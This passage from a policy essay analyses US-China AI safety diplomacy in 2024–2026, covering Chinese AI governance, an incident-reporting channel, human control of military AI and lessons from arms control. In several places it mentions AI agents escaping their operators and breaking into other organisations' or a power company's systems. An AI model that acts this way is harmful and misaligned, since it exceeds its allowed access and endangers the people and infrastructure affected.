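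It also expects a challenger to build substitutes at home, and China's reluctance to buy American chips fits that. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to develop its own, which he thought were probably many years behind. If he is right, buying fewer H200s slows Chinese developers now in return for independence later. Chinese chipmakers gain customers from the same policy, so their lobbying could also explain it.

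### The party, the ministries and the scientists

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials use it for dangers that Western governments usually keep apart. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) observes that China judges AI's dangers partly by what they could do to the regime and the party. By that standard, a chatbot that criticises Xi is a threat to control, as is an agent that escapes its operator.

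The party therefore has a domestic reason to endorse human control of AI, and would have one even if the United States were far behind. This motive doesn't explain why China signed in Paris but not in Seoul, because the party wanted control both times.

Scientists had a clearer influence on China's safety institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented at the Paris summit. Prominent experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, had spent years discussing extreme risks with foreign colleagues. They assembled a coalition of universities and laboratories and won official approval for it. The association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and it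 was not set up to test models as UK AISI does.

The association's history supports the idea of epistemic communities, because Chinese experts came to share concerns about loss of control with researchers in rival countries. But the government had a strategic reason to approve the association, because other countries were founding safety institutes and meeting without China, and the association could represent China at such meetings.

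Chinese firms have also made safety pledges. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, joined 15 other companies in making voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit, even though the Chinese government signed neither Seoul text. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. These pledges were mostly about risk testing and carried no penalties, so they aren't evidence that the firms wanted strict rules.

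Responsibility for AI remains divided within the Chinese government. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* names the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries and the main economic planning agency among the bodies that supervise AI. Many of the best technical experts work in research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models. Officials from the internet regulator and the planning agency have visited laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models, which suggests that Beijing's concern about AI is not only diplomatic. No public record shows how these agencies have argued over AI pledges.

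### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden's officials complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round that year. In November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China had earlier refused a similar clause at the military summit in Seoul.

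After Trump returned to office, Xi raised the subject again when they met in South Korea in October 2025. He named AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the areas for cooperation, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The White House's response was unclear. Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they established a trade council, and AI later became part of their governments' economic talks.

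Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did much of the preparation for the September summit. When they met in New York beforehand, American officials proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two countries held their "first dialogue" on AI during this round of trade consultations. It was the first within the trade process, but the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

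Trump and Xi endorsed the results in Washington. The American and Chinese statements both provided for an incident channel and another exchange on risks and benefits by November. But Trump ruled out going much further, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The remark is compatible with the agreement, because telling a rival about an accident doesn't require sharing a model or the methods behind it. But withholding that information limits what the channel can achieve. Suppose an American AI agent enters the computers of a Chinese power company. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. An attacker would also call to say it was an accident. Logs showing what the agent did and why would be more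 convincing, but would also reveal a good deal about the model.

### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

The Chinese government published an account of the Shenzhen meeting on the same day, 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is almost word for word what China had asked of developers in 2023. Xinhua attributed the statement to Xi alone, whereas it described a planned "action plan" on relations as something "the two sides agreed". The account contains nothing specific about military decisions or guardrails.

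The American version comes from remarks by Trump and Bessent. BigGo Finance quotes Trump telling NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitting that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is a weak source, but Trump said much the same at the White House on 20 November. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR carried by WGCU, quotes him saying that super intelligence may be "too super" and that he and Xi will "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He didn't say what these would require or when they would be ready, so the two leaders have so far stated only an intention to agree on guardrails.

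Bessent was more precise about military decisions, but the limits he described varied in strength within one CNBC interview, which Reuters reported. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

The last version would allow a general to approve an offensive at dawn and then let a thousand drones choose their own targets until evening, because a human was involved in launching the operation. Under the first version, someone would have to take part in each decision to strike. Even then, "involved" might mean pressing a button to accept a recommendation that nobody had time to check. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines in this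 way unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans.

Liao added that China's armed forces want AI so they can make decisions faster than their enemies. China would therefore have to make a real sacrifice under the strictest reading of the agreement, but almost none under the loosest. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported in late November that neither government had explained which operations counted as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

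### What was working by late November

| Understanding | American account | Chinese account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | A political statement without inspections |
| AI dialogue | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed | One session held, the next set for 27 November |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Agreed | Announced, but not in use in mid-November |
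| Guardrails | Trump says he and Xi agreed to create them | Not in Xinhua's account | Undefined |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed | Xi called for human control of AI in general | No published text or procedure |

udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news site, gave the date of the second session. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Its author, Gilad Abiri, who had earlier criticised the use of the China race as an argument against regulation, wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

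Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" reported through the channel would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. Both governments also need to hear about an incident before they can report it. Delo notes that no American federal law requires developers to tell the government, and that Chinese companies don't provide the necessary information either. Even if the channel opens on time, the two governments could therefore have very little to report through it.

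War on the Rocks compares these understandings with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid a war neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a related channel to computer attacks. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, which shows that it could work even when relations were bad. These measures can also lapse quickly, as when Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement in 2023.

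### Does agreement between rivals contradict structural theory?

The United States would refuse an agreement that gave China a large advantage or stopped the United States from using its lead. None of the understandings so far does either. Grieco's formula, applied below to invented figures, shows why a state that refuses most bargains with a rival could still accept these.

Suppose the United States gives three times as much weight to the gap between its gain and China's as to its own gain (a k of 3). An incident channel is worth 2 to the United States and 2.2 to China. After subtracting three times the gap of 0.2, the United States values the channel at 1.4 and agrees to it. A freeze on training larger models would reduce the danger much more. It would be worth 5 to the United States but 8 to China, which could use the time to catch up in chips. The United States therefore values the freeze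 at 5 − 9, or −4, and refuses it, even though its own gain would be larger than from the channel.

Accidental war is an unusually easy concern for rivals to share, because neither side can expect to gain from one. War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report produced with AI nearly "started a war" between China and the United States in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. If the episode was that serious, both governments had a reason to act even if they didn't trust each other.

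The channel might be less balanced than in the example. American companies disclosed most of the known incidents of 2026, so in an honest exchange China could learn more about American models than the United States learns about Chinese ones. Washington may accept this because the companies had already made many of the incidents public. But it may report less when an incident reveals something new.

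Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve talks. Structural theory usually expects the leading state to become more willing to accept limits as its rival catches up, but Chan was referring to talks, which leave the lead intact. He thought an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump's confidence matters even if it is mistaken, so part of the explanation is what he believes about the gap.

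The comparison between presidents also favours the structural explanation. Biden and Trump disagreed about domestic safety rules and the UN, but each reached an understanding with Xi on keeping humans in control of military force. Agreement was not automatic, though. The Geneva talks stopped, and official dialogue resumed only in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Those incidents probably raised both governments' estimates of the shared danger.

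Trump rejected "globalist regulation" but still reached the Shenzhen understanding with Xi. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his remarks on the day he met Xi. He seems to object much more to rules that other countries could impose on the United States than to a bargain he can negotiate himself. That preference is domestic in origin, and it affected the form of the agreement, which the two leaders reached in private without a common text.

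### What trade and the two leaders add

The American delegation in Geneva came mainly from the National Security Council and State Department, and the Chinese delegation mainly from the Foreign Ministry. In 2026 the lead negotiators, Bessent and He, were responsible for tariffs. This made AI easier to discuss, because they already met regularly, but it also made progress on AI easier to trade for something else.

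The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* explains that Beijing wanted to stop further American chip controls before the trade truce expired in January 2027. Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" because divisions within his administration were driving the latest restrictions. Xi could support vague language on AI to please Trump, who might then restrain his own officials.

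Washington announced chip restrictions three days before Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI. If AI safeguards were only a favour in a trade deal, China should have withheld them after the restrictions. Xi's call therefore suggests an interest in AI safety that didn't depend on the trade talks going well. The evidence is modest, because Xi was repeating old Chinese policy and would have gained little by staying silent.

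In Trump's cabinet, being hawkish on China did not rule out cooperating with it on AI. According to WGCU, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured chip sales to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. Bessent's department helped write the November chip restrictions, but he also led the AI talks. He wanted to keep China behind and to avoid an accident with it. A structural theorist would say that a leading state should want both. Reuters reported that Bessent told CNBC the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

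Trump also had domestic reasons to announce something. Technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and his party had just lost the congressional elections. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo argues that the election had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. The dates support him on AI, since Trump agreed to the channel and the dialogue in September, before the election. The talk of guardrails came only after the vote, but it also followed new outages and a new meeting with Xi, so it is hard to estimate how much the election contributed.

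Personal diplomacy probably affected the timing and warmth of the agreements more than their substance. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If that is true, the understandings may not outlast the two leaders. The September agreements have a better chance of lasting than the Shenzhen ones because officials negotiated them beforehand and both governments wrote them down.

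### What can rivals share without helping each other compete?

Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Whether that is wise depends on exactly what they exchange. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It finds cooperation relatively suitable on ways to verify what an AI developer is doing and on shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for handling an incident.

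Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share. The United States and China could safely agree that every developer should check whether a model can break into a power grid, but they could not safely exchange the prompts that got a model to do it. Only institutes from friendly countries can share such details in confidence.

Nuclear weapons offer a closer parallel than most, because the United States sometimes wanted its enemies' weapons to be safer. In the early 1960s American officials spoke publicly about permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being detonated without a code. The Soviet Union could copy the idea without seeing an American warhead. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of American assistance to nuclear rivals, argues that the difficulty of helping a rival depends on the technology's complexity. A state can convey a simple safety idea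 in a speech. More complex systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers pass on by working together, so helping a rival with them requires long contact and trust between technical experts and reveals more about the weapons.

American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began to build such contacts in the 1990s, when they worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The work ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Both countries still had an interest in preventing theft by terrorists, but cooperation had become politically impossible in Washington. The Nvidia spy scandal of November 2026 could have ended the AI talks too. Bessent said it did not come up when Trump met Xi a few days later, but a congressional investigation could still make contact between American and Chinese engineers very difficult.

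Basic AI incident reports resemble the simple locks. One government can tell another that an agent has escaped, which addresses it is attacking, and how to block it, much as companies already share warnings about computer viruses. Methods for keeping a powerful model under control may be closer to Ding's complex systems, because teaching a rival to control its models better might also make those models more useful to its army.

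Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing a state to attack. For many weapons, no arrangement does both. For example, a rule that humans must approve every strike is hard to check from outside, because a drone that needs permission looks the same as one that doesn't. Chinese inspectors could tell the difference by reading the drone's software, but they could then also look for ways to defeat the drone.

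*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the most powerful AI, starting from the risk that China or another rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. Washington could reduce that risk by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other states' survival. The paper finds this very hard to do if everyone is certain that only the United States will get such capabilities, and more feasible if rivals are unsure. Boasting about a lead of a year or more undermines this reassurance. Opening American projects to Chinese inspectors might be more reassuring, but the inspectors would also learn how China could catch up, which is what Trump had in mind when he refused to "open it up".
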